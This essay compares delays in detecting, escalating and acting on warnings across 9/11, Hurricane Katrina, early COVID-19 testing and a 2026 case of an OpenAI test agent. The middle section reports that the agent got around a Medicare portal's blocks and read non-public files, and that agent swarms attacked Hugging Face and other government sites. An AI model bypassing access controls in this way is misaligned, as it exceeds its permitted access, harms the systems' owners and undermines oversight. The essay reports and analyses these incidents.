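South Korea and the United States both authorised their first coronavirus test on February 4, as Kim points out. Private laboratories in South Korea also needed authorised tests, so the requirement alone cannot explain why the country was so far ahead by the end of the month.

In late January South Korean officials invited about 20 biotech companies to a meeting, asked them to develop tests and promised fast approval, according to *Steering the Private Sector in COVID-19 Diagnostic Test Kit Development* (Lee, 2020). The country had four confirmed cases when its disease control agency decided to bring in private laboratories. On January 28 the agency invited companies to submit their products, and the next day it published its own testing method for them to use as a reference. The agency and the Korean Society for Laboratory Medicine then compared the companies'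 kits with that method. Forty-seven medical institutions had completed training, passed a proficiency test and started work by February 7, which raised the country's capacity from 2,000 to 20,000 tests a day. These dates come from *Optimal Timing for Expanding Diagnostic Laboratories, South Korea* (Park, Kim and Lee, 2025).

The table below compares the two countries, using The Washington Post's figures for South Korean testing and for American tests up to February 12.

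| Date | United States | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| February 4 | The FDA authorises the CDC's kit | Regulators authorise a company's kit |
| February 7–8 | Public health laboratories find that the CDC's kit does not work | 47 medical institutions start testing |
| Mid-February | 2,009 tests in total by February 12 | About 1,000 people tested each day |
| End of February | 998 people tested by the CDC in total by February 27 | More than 10,000 people tested each day |

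South Korea has about a sixth of the population of the United States. By the end of February it was testing around ten times as many people in a day as the CDC had tested in six weeks.

Much of this speed came from changes made after an earlier failure. In 2015 a traveller brought MERS to South Korea, and 186 people caught it, many of them in hospitals. At first only the government's laboratories could test for it. Private laboratories had no approved kits, and it took time to work out which unapproved ones were safe to use. After the outbreak, the government changed the regulations under its Medical Device Act so that the disease control agency could ask for kits to be exempted from the usual review in an emergency. This power was first used in 2016, for Zika and MERS tests. Bringing private laboratories into testing took about 60 days for Zika but only ten for COVID-19, because the procedures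 already existed and the tests worked on the same principle.

South Korea also benefited from a strong biotech industry and a government budget for infectious diseases that had more than doubled in 2016. The new laboratories were already working when the country's first very large outbreak, in a church in Daegu, came to light on February 18.

Kim argues that the American system was slow to expand testing because Congress had designed it for distributing treatments after an attack, while the South Korean system covered only diagnostic tests and other devices. This is at most part of the explanation, because the FDA had issued 17 emergency use authorisations for tests during the 2009 H1N1 flu pandemic. How the two governments used their powers mattered more. South Korea recruited several manufacturers before it knew whether it would need them and checked their kits itself, while the FDA mostly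 waited for developers to apply.

Park and colleagues work for the South Korean agency whose record they are judging. Many other experts there thought the preparations after MERS had been insufficient, partly because the government had not built specialised hospitals for infectious diseases (*COVID-19 in South Korea*). But the dates of the authorisations and the number of laboratories are strong evidence that testing, at least, expanded quickly.

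### The FDA's defence

The FDA denied that its rules had been a roadblock. It had authorised the CDC's test a day after receiving the complete request, and New York State's just as quickly. Dozens of developers were discussing tests with the agency by the third week of February, but none of those still waiting had completed a formal application. Officials took this to mean that the laboratories had limited ability or interest. *What Went Wrong With COVID-19 Testing?* (Brennan, 2020) reports that in March the agency also blamed the slow deployment of commercial tests.

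The FDA's stronger argument is that bad tests do harm. A false negative can send an infected person back to work or into a nursing home, and a false positive can put a healthy person in a ward with infected patients. The HHS Office of Inspector General found that, of the first seven laboratories to use the February 29 policy, one withdrew its test because of contamination, and three others had problems with the design of their tests or the evidence for them. The FDA later analysed 125 EUA requests for laboratory-developed tests and found such problems in 82.

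The agency's best evidence came from antibody tests, which look in a person's blood for signs of a past infection and cannot diagnose a current one. The FDA considered them less urgent, so on March 16 it let developers sell them without an emergency use authorisation, provided they had checked the tests themselves, notified the agency and supplied suitable information. By the end of April, 164 commercial antibody tests were on the market under this policy. Some worked poorly, and others were sold with false claims that they could diagnose COVID-19 or that the FDA had approved them.

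On May 4, when it had reviewed only 12 of these tests, the FDA told commercial manufacturers to request EUAs within ten business days or stop distributing their products. The National Cancer Institute evaluated many of the tests for the FDA. By November 2020, the FDA had removed 167 antibody tests from its list of permitted products. By early 2021, it had found that two-thirds of the requests for tests the institute evaluated lacked adequate performance data. FDA officials have since called the March policy "flawed".

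The antibody episode shows that abandoning review was a mistake, but it does not show that the FDA was right to hold back hospital laboratories in February. The antibody policy let any manufacturer sell unreviewed tests nationwide. The February policy covered only certified laboratories using their own tests, and they still had to submit their evidence within weeks. The 82 problematic requests are more relevant, but the inspector general could not say how many patients had received wrong results, and many of those patients would otherwise have had no test.

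The shortage of applications is a weak defence, because the FDA's requirements partly caused it. Developers could not obtain virus samples, and many laboratories did not know they could apply. Brett Giroir, whom the administration put in charge of testing in March, said of the laboratories, "If they thought it was a barrier, it becomes a barrier." He also told The Washington Post that the new policy was right and might have been useful earlier.

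The FDA could have checked tests without making every laboratory wait. The HHS Office of Inspector General recommended that it look into certifying qualified laboratories before an emergency, signing contracts with manufacturers in advance and having the government validate all emergency tests. Certified laboratories could then start using their own tests immediately. The FDA agreed with the recommendations. In May 2022 it signed an agreement with the CDC and laboratory associations to improve communication. It has since accepted advice from the consultants Booz Allen Hamilton to develop a framework for validating tests for new diseases (FDA).

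### Swabs and reagents

Laboratories with permission to test still needed materials, and shortages of these added to the delivery lag. Testing stops if a laboratory runs out of swabs, tubes of liquid to carry them in, or reagents, the chemicals that extract and copy the virus's genetic material.

By mid-March hospitals were running short of all of them. "Our supply chain doesn't double every few days," Greninger said. Geoffrey Baird, who ran the University of Washington's laboratory medicine department, told Ioffe that he did not know what his capacity would be in the near future. Few other departments could match his in money, staff and donated equipment. It was aiming for 8,000 tests a day, but it also needed more trained staff and ventilated hoods for handling the virus safely.

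The national stockpile held neither swabs nor reagents. The FDA helped arrange military flights that brought swabs from northern Italy, and let laboratories use other supplies without amending their EUAs. It also contacted more than 1,000 manufacturers about possible shortages, but only about a third replied.

Earlier authorisation would not have prevented these shortages, because demand was growing worldwide, but it might have eased them. Laboratories that expected to test patients in February would have had a reason to order supplies before hospitals in Europe and the United States were competing for them. American laboratories were running almost 100,000 tests a day by the end of March, according to Brennan.

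### The dispute over laboratory-developed tests

The pandemic revived an older argument about whether the FDA should regulate laboratory-developed tests. In August 2020 the Department of Health and Human Services announced that the FDA could not require reviews of these tests without making a formal rule. The next administration withdrew that policy in November 2021.

In May 2024 the FDA issued a rule that would have phased in, over four years, most of its commercial test requirements for laboratory-developed tests. The agency argued that laboratory-developed tests had become more complex, reached far more patients than before and were sometimes inaccurate. Laboratories replied that CLIA already regulated them and that the cost of complying would force them to drop tests for rare diseases.

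Two laboratory associations sued, and on March 31, 2025, a federal judge in Texas struck the rule down. He held that a laboratory-developed test is a professional service, not a device the FDA can regulate. The government did not appeal, and in September 2025 the FDA restored the earlier wording of its regulations. CLIA and state rules therefore continue to govern tests laboratories make for themselves, while companies still need the FDA's permission to sell kits.

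The case was not about emergencies, but if other courts follow the judge's reasoning, the FDA could not make a hospital laboratory obtain an EUA for its own test in the next epidemic. That would remove the step that delayed the University of Washington, but it would also leave the FDA with less power to stop a bad test. CLIA inspectors do not review each new test before a laboratory uses it.

### Fifteen days to reach the commissioner

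The table follows the public health laboratories' warning that the country did not have enough working tests.

| Lag | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The CDC's kit reaches New York City's laboratory, February 8 | Technicians find that it does not work, the same day | Hours |
| Recognition | The failed test, February 8 | Becker warns a CDC official of a possible "disaster", February 9 | 1 day |
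| Escalation | Becker's warning, February 9 | His association writes to the FDA's commissioner, February 24 | 15 days |
| Authorisation | The letter, February 24 | The FDA lets laboratories use their own tests, February 29 | 5 days |
| Delivery | The new policy, February 29 | The University of Washington tests its first patients, March 2 | 2 days |

The delivery lag was much longer for laboratories that had no test ready. When the policy changed, the University of Washington's application had been with the FDA for 10 or 11 days without a decision.

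## The OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal, June to November 2026

In June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing entered part of an Australian government website without permission. OpenAI had recorded the intrusion by August 12 but did not tell the government until September 10. Its e-mail took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

The website was the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, where researchers look up spending under Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, ran the website, and nobody there had noticed the intrusion.

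Most of the detailed timeline comes from almost 100 pages of e-mails and text messages, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) puts in order. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled the messages in Parliament on November 23 after a senator's request. Messages written at the time are better evidence than later recollections, but these came from the government, so they reveal less about what happened inside OpenAI.

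### Three dates for one intrusion

News reports date the intrusion to June 18, June 19 or July 18. The agent got in between about 4 and 5 a.m. Canberra time on Friday, June 19, which was late morning on June 18 in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese used the American date when he announced the incident.

The July date was a mistake in an early Associated Press story, which AsiaOne published as *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). The AP corrected the date to June 18 in the version Fortune published as *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026).

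The 84-day figure in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* runs from the American date of the intrusion to the Australian date of the e-mail. In Canberra time, which the rest of this account uses, the delay was just under 83 days.

### OpenAI's 83 days

OpenAI's researchers had asked the agent, an internal model without the usual safeguards of the company's public products, to research public spending on medicine. When the portal blocked its requests, the agent got around the blocks and read both public and non-public files. Nobody had told it to break in, so the case fits the definition of an AI control incident in the American guidance of October 2026.

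The company learned of this only later. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, an American technology firm, in July, the company began to search the records of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" for similar behaviour. Its security team had documented the Medicare case by August 12, up to 54 days after the intrusion.

OpenAI then waited at least another 29 days before it contacted the Australian government. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on October 6 that the company had wanted a fuller picture of what had happened before it contacted anyone affected, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The same practice of confirming before escalating delayed news of the broken levees in New Orleans. Kwon conceded that the response was "not good enough" and that it would have been better to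 inform people "even with partial information".

OpenAI had a lot to check. Its review covers about 50 petabytes of data, uses around 7,000 processors and costs more than $500,000 a day. But it did not need to finish the review to tell Services Australia that the portal had a weakness and that an agent had used it. Because it said nothing, the people who could fix the government server did not learn of the weakness until a month after OpenAI did.

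Someone with worse intentions might have found the same hole in that time. A month was far too long if Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, is even roughly right about how fast attackers now work. He said AI had cut the time they take to exploit a newly detected vulnerability from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

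OpenAI also had better ways to reach the government than the e-mail it sent. On September 1 its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, in person. HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI*, citing The Guardian Australia, notes that this was nine days before the e-mail and almost a month after the company discovered the breach. It is unclear whether Altman knew about the breach by then.

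Kwon said his colleagues had used an ordinary inbox because they were "thinking about this as a technical situation" and wanted to reach their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. This was a sensible way to get a server repaired, but a poor way to tell a government that an AI system had broken into one of its websites, because the technical staff could not decide how the country should respond.

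### The e-mail in the public inbox

The e-mail arrived at 2:42 a.m. on Thursday, September 10, at an address for the public to report security problems. OpenAI wrote that one of its models had used a "security vulnerability" to read internal files. The company said it had found no evidence of access to patients' records or personal information, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

Services Australia's cybersecurity team did not find the message until 2:12 p.m. on Friday, 35½ hours after it arrived, during what the agency called a "daily sweep" of the inbox. Gallagher admitted that the agency could have managed the inbox better. She said that staff checked it once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. A daily check does not fully explain the delay, because a sweep at the same time on Thursday would have found the e-mail a day earlier.

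The team began to triage the message on Friday afternoon but did not start checking whether the vulnerability was real until Monday, September 14. Garrett McDonald, the agency's head of cybersecurity, gave other technology executives "an initial heads-up" about "a potential vulnerability". Analysts in the agency's cybersecurity operations centre continued checking overnight. The centre operates around the clock, so somebody could presumably have begun this work on Friday night.

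On Tuesday the team confirmed the vulnerability with the help of penetration testers, who attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. The agency reported the matter that day to the Australian Cyber Security Centre, part of the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency.

Services Australia had good reason to check the report, because anyone can write to a public address and claim to be OpenAI, and a false report could have led staff to shut down a useful service. The team was also right to begin repairs and extra protection on Monday without waiting for the final confirmation, since this work would do little harm if the report proved false.

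However, the agency was checking whether a security hole existed when OpenAI had already reported that an agent had got in through one. The agency needed information from OpenAI to find out what the agent had done. Gallagher said that officials were not confident they knew what it had done until they held a technical briefing with the company on September 22. OpenAI had offered a briefing 12 days earlier.

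An audit by ANAO, the national audit office, had already found that Services Australia had only partly put in place effective ways to investigate, respond to and recover from cyber incidents. The agency agreed to ten recommendations.

### From the agency to the prime minister

At a press conference in New York, where he was attending the United Nations General Assembly, Albanese said that Services Australia told Gallagher at the end of the week in which it confirmed the vulnerability (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). He said that he and his own office heard at the weekend. This timing matches the tabled documents, which show that his office learned of the incident on Saturday, September 19, nine days after the e-mail.

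The National Office of Cyber Security, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute also heard only after the same nine days, although the Australian Cyber Security Centre had known since Tuesday. The institute monitors, tests and analyses new AI models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026). Its staff were therefore well placed to see why an agent that ignored its limits mattered more than an ordinary software fault, but they did not have the e-mail.

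Albanese defended the pace, saying it had not been clear what had happened, and praised the Signals Directorate for establishing the facts quickly. He spoke to Altman before making the incident public on September 24 (September 23 in New York). Albanese said Altman accepted that OpenAI's protocols had not been good enough.

The messages also show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. On September 16, OpenAI had published a framework for reporting its models' misbehaviour, along with six reports, none of which appeared to mention the Medicare portal. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI puts cases affecting other organisations on a "slow track" for security reasons. Holding back publication while a victim repairs its system is reasonable, but that does not justify telling the victim late.

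The table divides the 97 days between the intrusion and the announcement.

| Lag | Start | End | Length | Where the time went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The agent enters the portal, June 19 | OpenAI documents the intrusion, by August 12 | Up to 54 days | OpenAI, although government systems also missed it |
| Escalation | OpenAI's internal record, by August 12 | It e-mails Services Australia, September 10 | At least 29 days | OpenAI |
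| Detection of the warning | The e-mail arrives, September 10 | Staff find it, September 11 | 35½ hours | Services Australia |
| Recognition | Staff find the e-mail, September 11 | They confirm the vulnerability, September 15 | 4 days | Services Australia |
| Escalation | The confirmation, September 15 | The prime minister's office hears, September 19 | 4 days | Government |
| Authorisation | The prime minister's office hears, September 19 | Albanese announces the incident and a review, September 24 | 5 days | Government |

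OpenAI says it was still working out what had happened, which would make its 29 days recognition lag. They count here as escalation lag because the company already knew enough to send a warning. The table has no row for delivery because Services Australia started repairing the portal before any minister knew about it. By September 24 the government had closed the portal and moved its data to more secure systems.

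The company accounts for 83 of the 97 days. But the government could also have detected the intrusion in June, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese asked investigators to find out why its systems had missed it. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not reported it.

### A small breach as evidence

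The incident did little harm. No patient records are known to have been read, and when Albanese announced the breach, investigators had found no sign of a wider compromise of Services Australia's network. Marles called the material "not particularly sensitive", and the government has since published it. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the portal was an old system separate from the rest of Medicare, and quotes Marles calling the impact "relatively minor".

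Some early reassurances were too strong. Marles said that contacts with three other sites, including the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's, appeared to be "entirely normal". The timeline in the tabled documents shows that the agent had tried and failed to get non-public medical data from the institute. By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state government websites.

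The delay at the inbox is good evidence of a weakness that could matter in a serious case. It happened before anyone had read the e-mail, so a report of stolen patient records sent to the same address would have waited just as long. OpenAI's slow detection is also worrying, whatever the agent did, because the company was not watching closely enough in June to catch it. Kwon said OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, which had allowed it to alert the government of New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours.

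The eight days between the discovery of the e-mail and the call to the prime minister's office are weaker evidence. OpenAI had told staff that it knew of no access to personal information, so they had grounds to treat the message as routine. If it had described an attack on hospitals, they might well have called a minister on the first evening.

The case also cannot show how quickly Australia could stop an agent that was still at work, because this one had finished 12 weeks before the e-mail arrived. Nobody had to decide under pressure whether to shut down a public service or demand that a company switch off its model. A single incident also cannot establish how often agents do this. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, told the hearing that a review of hundreds of millions of transcripts had found no similar breach of an Australian government website, but the company had reviewed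 its own records.

### Hugging Face and the American agencies

The attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, came to light much sooner than the Medicare intrusion. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and press coverage date the attack to July 11–13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, five days after it began, and OpenAI found on July 20 that a swarm of its own agents was probably responsible. In the Medicare case, the victim noticed nothing and had to wait for OpenAI's review. The agent entered the Medicare portal 22 days before the attack on Hugging Face, so if OpenAI had detected that intrusion at once, it would have had time to tighten its controls.

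American agencies also heard late, about activity that seems to have been less serious. According to Metz, Stone and Bleiberg, OpenAI said on September 25 that it had notified "dozens" of organisations about possible effects on their websites. Its models had visited sites run by the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026) notes that the company found no access to non-public information at the commission. Altman said that the work was slower than he would like and that OpenAI was prioritising by severity. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a failed attempt by AI agents to hack a Department of Education website on June 17. The outside researchers found the attempt in a public web archive and told the department on September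 25, 100 days after it happened. The department said it had seen no effect on its services.

### The review and the planned law

Albanese's department led the taskforce he announced on September 24, which also included Services Australia, the Signals Directorate and the bodies that had learned of the incident late. On November 10 he accepted all 18 of its recommendations. The Standard reports that the government will set up an AI safety regulator with the power to penalise companies and evaluate their models, and plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. Until then companies can choose whether to report incidents. Both OpenAI and Anthropic told Parliament that they would welcome a duty to report them.

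The government is considering six duties for AI companies, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. They would have to:

- maintain safety controls throughout a model's development and use
- identify and manage serious risks
- notify the government promptly of incidents
- allow independent assessments of their models
- publish their safety frameworks
- respond to changes in standards and rules.

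A reporting deadline would mainly shorten delays like the one that began on August 12, when OpenAI knew about the breach but did not disclose it. If the deadline ran only from when a company discovered an incident, it would not affect the 54 days before August 12, and it could even reward companies for not looking for incidents. The duty to maintain safety controls could close this gap if the standards require companies to monitor their agents during tests. The government has not said how long companies will have to report.

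Albanese said the standards would also prescribe a proper way to notify the government, so the next warning should not go to a public inbox. Officials will still need to sort the reports quickly. Services Australia took four days to validate one report, and OpenAI alone had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide by early October. A short deadline will also lead to more reports from senders who do not yet know what happened.

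The review also proposed changes to criminal law, including a "failure to prevent" offence for a company that creates a model and does not take reasonable steps to stop it from doing harm (Mayger, 2026, *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*). The threat of prosecution could make companies more careful, but it could also discourage them from reporting evidence against themselves. The government expects to give companies that report on time some protection from penalties, which would reduce this risk.

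OpenAI will probably face no penalty. It apologised in September, and it is not clear that the breach broke any Australian law, according to Daily Excelsior's *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*. The Australian Federal Police told Parliament that it had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

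## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares the five lags in each case, with the longest in bold.

| Case | Detection | Recognition | Escalation | Authorisation | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazmi's arrival, 2000–2001 | About 7 weeks | **More than 17 months** | 2 days | 6 days | 13 days, unfinished |
| Moussaoui's belongings, 2001 | Not timed | About 1 day | About 4 days | **22 days, until after the attacks** | None in time |
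| American 11 | Almost none | 11 minutes | 13 minutes | 8 minutes | **39 minutes** |
| United 93 | Under a minute | 4 minutes | 2 minutes | **29 minutes, no decision** | None |
| News of the levee breaches, 2005 | A few hours at most | **About 21 hours** | 5½ hours | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Buses for New Orleans, 2005 | None | About 8 hours | Almost none | **About 36 hours** | About 30 hours |
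| The CDC's test kit, 2020 | 1 day | 2 to 3 days | 1 to 2 days | **16 days** | 2 days |
| Laboratories waiting for the FDA, 2020 | Hours | 1 day | **15 days** | 5 days | 2 days |
| Medicare portal, 2026 | **Up to 54 days**, then 1½ days for the e-mail | 4 days | At least 29 days, then 4 more | 5 days | Repairs began before ministers knew |

Authorisation was the longest lag in four of the nine cases, and detection was the longest in only one. Somebody in a responsible organisation usually noticed the danger early, and most of the delay came from working out what it meant, telling the right person or getting a decision.

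These results depend partly on which event the delays are measured from. If we measure from the CIA's discovery of Khalid al-Mihdhar's visa instead of Nawaf al-Hazmi's flight, escalation becomes the longest lag, at more than 19 months. The Medicare row is also uncertain, because OpenAI may have noticed the intrusion before it documented it. If it noticed before about July 30, it took longer to warn Australia than to notice the intrusion.

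### Information barriers

Rules on sharing information did the most damage in the search for Hazmi and Mihdhar. They also made the FBI agent Harry Samit reluctant to discuss Zacarias Moussaoui with a prosecutor, but they explain much less about the other crises. Staff at the Homeland Security Operations Center received reports of broken levees and were free to pass them on. No rule seems to have stopped the CDC from telling the FDA sooner how few laboratories could use its test kit, or OpenAI from warning Australia in August.

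Less than two years before the September 11 attacks, American agencies had shared information about terrorism quickly. In December 1999 Jordan arrested 16 al Qaeda members who were planning bombings, and an American customs agent caught Ahmed Ressam bringing explosives in from Canada. The 9/11 Commission found that agencies then shared information freely, including the FBI, which at other times shared almost none. Some intelligence reached local police departments and airport managers who had never seen such material. Television news also covered the arrests, so even officials without a security clearance could learn that terrorists were trying to attack the country.

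Congress had not yet loosened the law, so custom and attention must have mattered as well as legal barriers. But even during this alert, in early January 2000, the CIA held back the draft report about Mihdhar's visa. The government relaxed once the alert ended, and the former head of the CIA's al Qaeda unit thought his overworked staff might have let up too.

### Confirmation before escalation

Officials waited for certainty before September 11, during Katrina and after the Medicare intrusion. The CDC made a different mistake in 2020 when it shipped its COVID-19 test kit before anyone had checked it with the right procedure.

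In the foreword to a study of Pearl Harbor, Thomas Schelling wrote that people wait to act until they feel certain it is time, and by then it is usually too late (quoted in SKMurphy, *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018).

*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* models an analyst's choice between alerting a decision maker now and waiting to learn more. A much simpler version shows what the choice depends on. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *L* the extra harm from waiting if it is, and *C* the harm from a false alarm. Alerting now is better when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, that is, when *p* is greater than *C* / (*C* + *L*). If waiting would do 19 times as much harm as a false alarm, the chance of real danger has to be above 5 percent. If the two harms are equal, it has to be above 50 percent.

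By this measure, Matthew Broderick needed very little evidence to telephone Michael Chertoff about the levees, while ordering an evacuation requires more. False alarms also do more harm as they accumulate, because the people who receive them stop paying attention. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, told the Commission that there were tens of thousands of threat warnings, and probably hundreds of thousands. He thought a warning about suicide hijackings would have been hard to spot among them.

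The fastest responders acted while they were still checking the facts. Ben Sliney's command centre ordered every aircraft to land before anyone knew how many hijackers remained in the air. Services Australia began repairing its portal before its testers had confirmed the weakness. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* similarly urges American leaders to make military plans that do not depend on a clear warning.

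### Standards stricter than the law

Some conditions came from habit or from an official's reading of a rule, and other people then treated them as fixed. FBI headquarters would not seek a warrant in the Moussaoui case without a link to a "recognized" foreign power, although the surveillance act did not mention recognition. It also barred criminal investigators from any interview with Mihdhar, when the law would have allowed them to take part. Chertoff reserved the Catastrophic Incident Annex for disasters with little or no notice, but its text set no such limit.

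The FDA is harder to classify. It had long claimed authority over laboratory-developed tests, so it was applying the law as it understood it when it expected hospitals to seek authorisation. A judge did not reject that understanding until 2025. Excessive legal caution does not explain the late buses, because nobody doubted that FEMA could order them, and it does not explain OpenAI's silence either.

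Major General Larry Arnold let the Otis fighters launch and left the formal authorisation for later. This was a modest risk, since he could have called them back. The Coast Guard did not have to take a legal risk, because Congress had already given its crews broad authority to rescue people.

### Waiting for a request

FEMA's handling of the buses is the clearest example of a response that depended on requests, although that dependence was only part of the problem. Governor Kathleen Blanco asked for the buses, but FEMA still took 36 hours to order them. The FDA also mostly waited for test developers to apply, and the military expected the FAA to ask for fighter jets.

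Similarly, the NSA saw its job as supporting agencies such as the CIA, so it waited for them to ask before researching the men in the intercepted messages. The Commission believed that if the CIA had asked for Hazmi's full name, the State Department could have found that he had received an American visa in Jeddah at almost the same time as Mihdhar.

This cause had little to do with the delay in news about the levees, because federal officials were already asking about them. It also did not affect the CDC's distribution of test kits, which was quick.

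The Coast Guard and South Korea's disease control agency acted without waiting to be asked. They also had the means to act, since the Coast Guard had its own helicopters and South Korea had procedures for checking companies' tests. FEMA owned few buses, so permission to act without a request would have helped it only if it had arranged transport in advance.

### Single source of supply

Only the testing crisis clearly shows dependence on one supplier. South Korea avoided this by recruiting several manufacturers early.

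In two other cases, officials relied too heavily on one source of information. The report that the New Orleans levees had held came from a single qualified answer by Blanco, and Australia learned of the Medicare intrusion from the company whose agent had caused it. Unlike a second test factory, which can replace a lost supply, a second report helps only if its author has seen the evidence independently.

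### Unclear lead

Nobody was clearly in charge of the hunt for Hazmi and Mihdhar, the FAA's request for fighters or the federal response in Louisiana. James Pavitt, the CIA's head of operations, told the Commission that everyone involved had been responsible for tracking the two men. The Commission compared the agencies to hospital specialists who each order tests and prescribe drugs, with no attending physician to coordinate them.

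Leaders could not fix this by issuing a general order. In December 1998 George Tenet, the CIA's director, wrote that "we are at war" and that he wanted no resources spared. The NSA's director thought this applied only to the CIA, while CIA officials thought Tenet was addressing the other agencies.

Clear authority does not guarantee a quick or sound decision. Authority was clearer in the Moussaoui case, but FBI headquarters refused to seek the warrant. Stephen Lindstrom led the CDC's work on the test kit but had too many jobs.

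Several people or agencies can share the authority to decide. In Mississippi, federal and state officials shared command after Katrina, and the FDA changed its policy on COVID-19 testing as a result of a meeting at which several agencies had to agree.

### How much organisational structure explains

Amy Zegart argues in *September 11 and the Adaptation Failure of U.S. Intelligence Agencies* that policymakers knew about the terrorist threat and wanted reform but could not make the agencies adapt after the Cold War. Her book *Spying Blind* blames resistance inside the agencies, the self-interest of politicians and career officials, and the federal government's fragmented structure. She counts 23 opportunities to disrupt the plot, while the Commission listed ten.

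If she is right about organisations in general, we would expect people to have identified the weaknesses before the crisis and still failed to fix them. This happened repeatedly. The Hurricane Pam exercise produced no plan for evacuating survivors, the CDC published a quality manual without a deadline for adopting it, and auditors had already criticised Services Australia's handling of cyber incidents.

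Structure explains less well why organisations under the same rules performed so differently. On September 11, Boston's controllers called the military themselves, while Cleveland's asked for permission. During Katrina, Mississippi and Louisiana performed differently under the same National Response Plan, as did the Coast Guard and FEMA within the same department.

Responsible Statecraft (2021) also disputes the claim that the CIA could not change. The agency had brought together officers from different specialities and set up a unit devoted to Osama bin Laden. In early 2001 the intelligence agencies named his group as the greatest danger to the United States in their annual threat assessment, which the article calls a strategic success. The Commission was more critical, finding that the agencies had produced no national estimate of terrorism since 1997 and that the chief of the Counterterrorist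 Center's new strategic analysis branch started work on September 10, 2001.

Both accounts can be right, because the CIA changed its structure more than its habits. The draft about Mihdhar's visa stalled inside the new bin Laden unit. An office with staff from several agencies still needs someone responsible for getting information to the people who can use it. Dahl praises the book in *Erik Dahl reviews Amy Zegart, Spying Blind*, but notes that not all experts accept organisational factors as the main explanation for the attacks.

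### Signals that are clear only afterwards

*Pearl Harbor* (Wohlstetter, 1962) examines how American intelligence failed to foresee the attack even though it could read top-secret Japanese codes. The 9/11 Commission quoted Wohlstetter's remark that before an event a signal is "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings".

In his 2004 review of the Commission's report, quoted in Memex's *Richard Posner on the 9/11 Commission Report*, the federal judge Richard Posner accepted that hindsight reveals missed opportunities. But he thought the Commission was too quick to blame them on systemic failures that a new structure could correct, when the causes might have been bad luck, the enemy's skill or the number of targets. In a later book, quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, he wrote that successful surprise attacks follow a pattern that reorganisation is "unlikely to be able to disrupt".

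If Wohlstetter is right, recognition should be the longest lag. It was the longest in two of the nine cases, and Hazmi's arrival fits her description well. The levees fit less well, because forecasters had warned of this flood and officials had rehearsed it. The Moussaoui case does not fit, since recognition took only about a day. Posner's argument applies to attacks, so it does not explain the delays in sending buses or approving tests, where no enemy was hiding anything.

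Looking at what people said before the outcome helps guard against hindsight. In 1998 Clarke ran a paper exercise in which terrorists filled a Learjet with explosives and flew it towards Washington. Pentagon officials said they could launch fighters from Langley, but they would need rules of engagement from the president and had no way to get them. The exercise did not settle the problem, and on September 11 the Langley pilots never received the order to shoot.

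This is strong evidence that the authorisation gap was visible in advance, but it does not mean that officials should have expected the attack itself. In August 1999, FAA analysts listed a suicide hijacking among their scenarios but judged it unlikely because it would give the hijackers no chance to bargain for prisoners. Clarke admitted that his policy advice would not have prevented the attacks even if the government had adopted it at once.

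The Commission thought analysts could partly overcome the problem by deciding beforehand which signals to look for. After Pearl Harbor, intelligence agencies developed a four-step method: imagine how an enemy might attack, identify telltale signs, collect intelligence on those signs, and prepare defences. The Counterterrorist Center did not apply this method to aircraft. If it had, the Commission argued, it would soon have seen that the terrorists needed a suicide operative who could fly a large jet. A suspect seeking time on an airliner simulator would then have been a warning sign. The argument is persuasive, although the commissioners already knew which kind of attack to analyse.

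### Leaders, money and staff

Individual decisions lengthened several delays. Michael Brown bypassed Chertoff, Broderick waited for confirmation, and Lindstrom did not recall the kits after a check gave a worrying result. But poor leadership was probably not the main cause, because similar delays occurred under different administrations and in two countries, often among officials ranked far below any minister.

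Good preparation can also make up for missing leaders. Troy writes in *Heading Off the Next Pandemic* that the Obama administration used the Bush administration's flu plan during the 2009 swine flu outbreak, when the Senate had not confirmed any of its top 20 health appointees. Troy had worked on pandemic preparations under Bush, so he had a reason to praise the plan. Even so, the vacancies are some evidence against the view that a quick response depends mainly on who is at the top.

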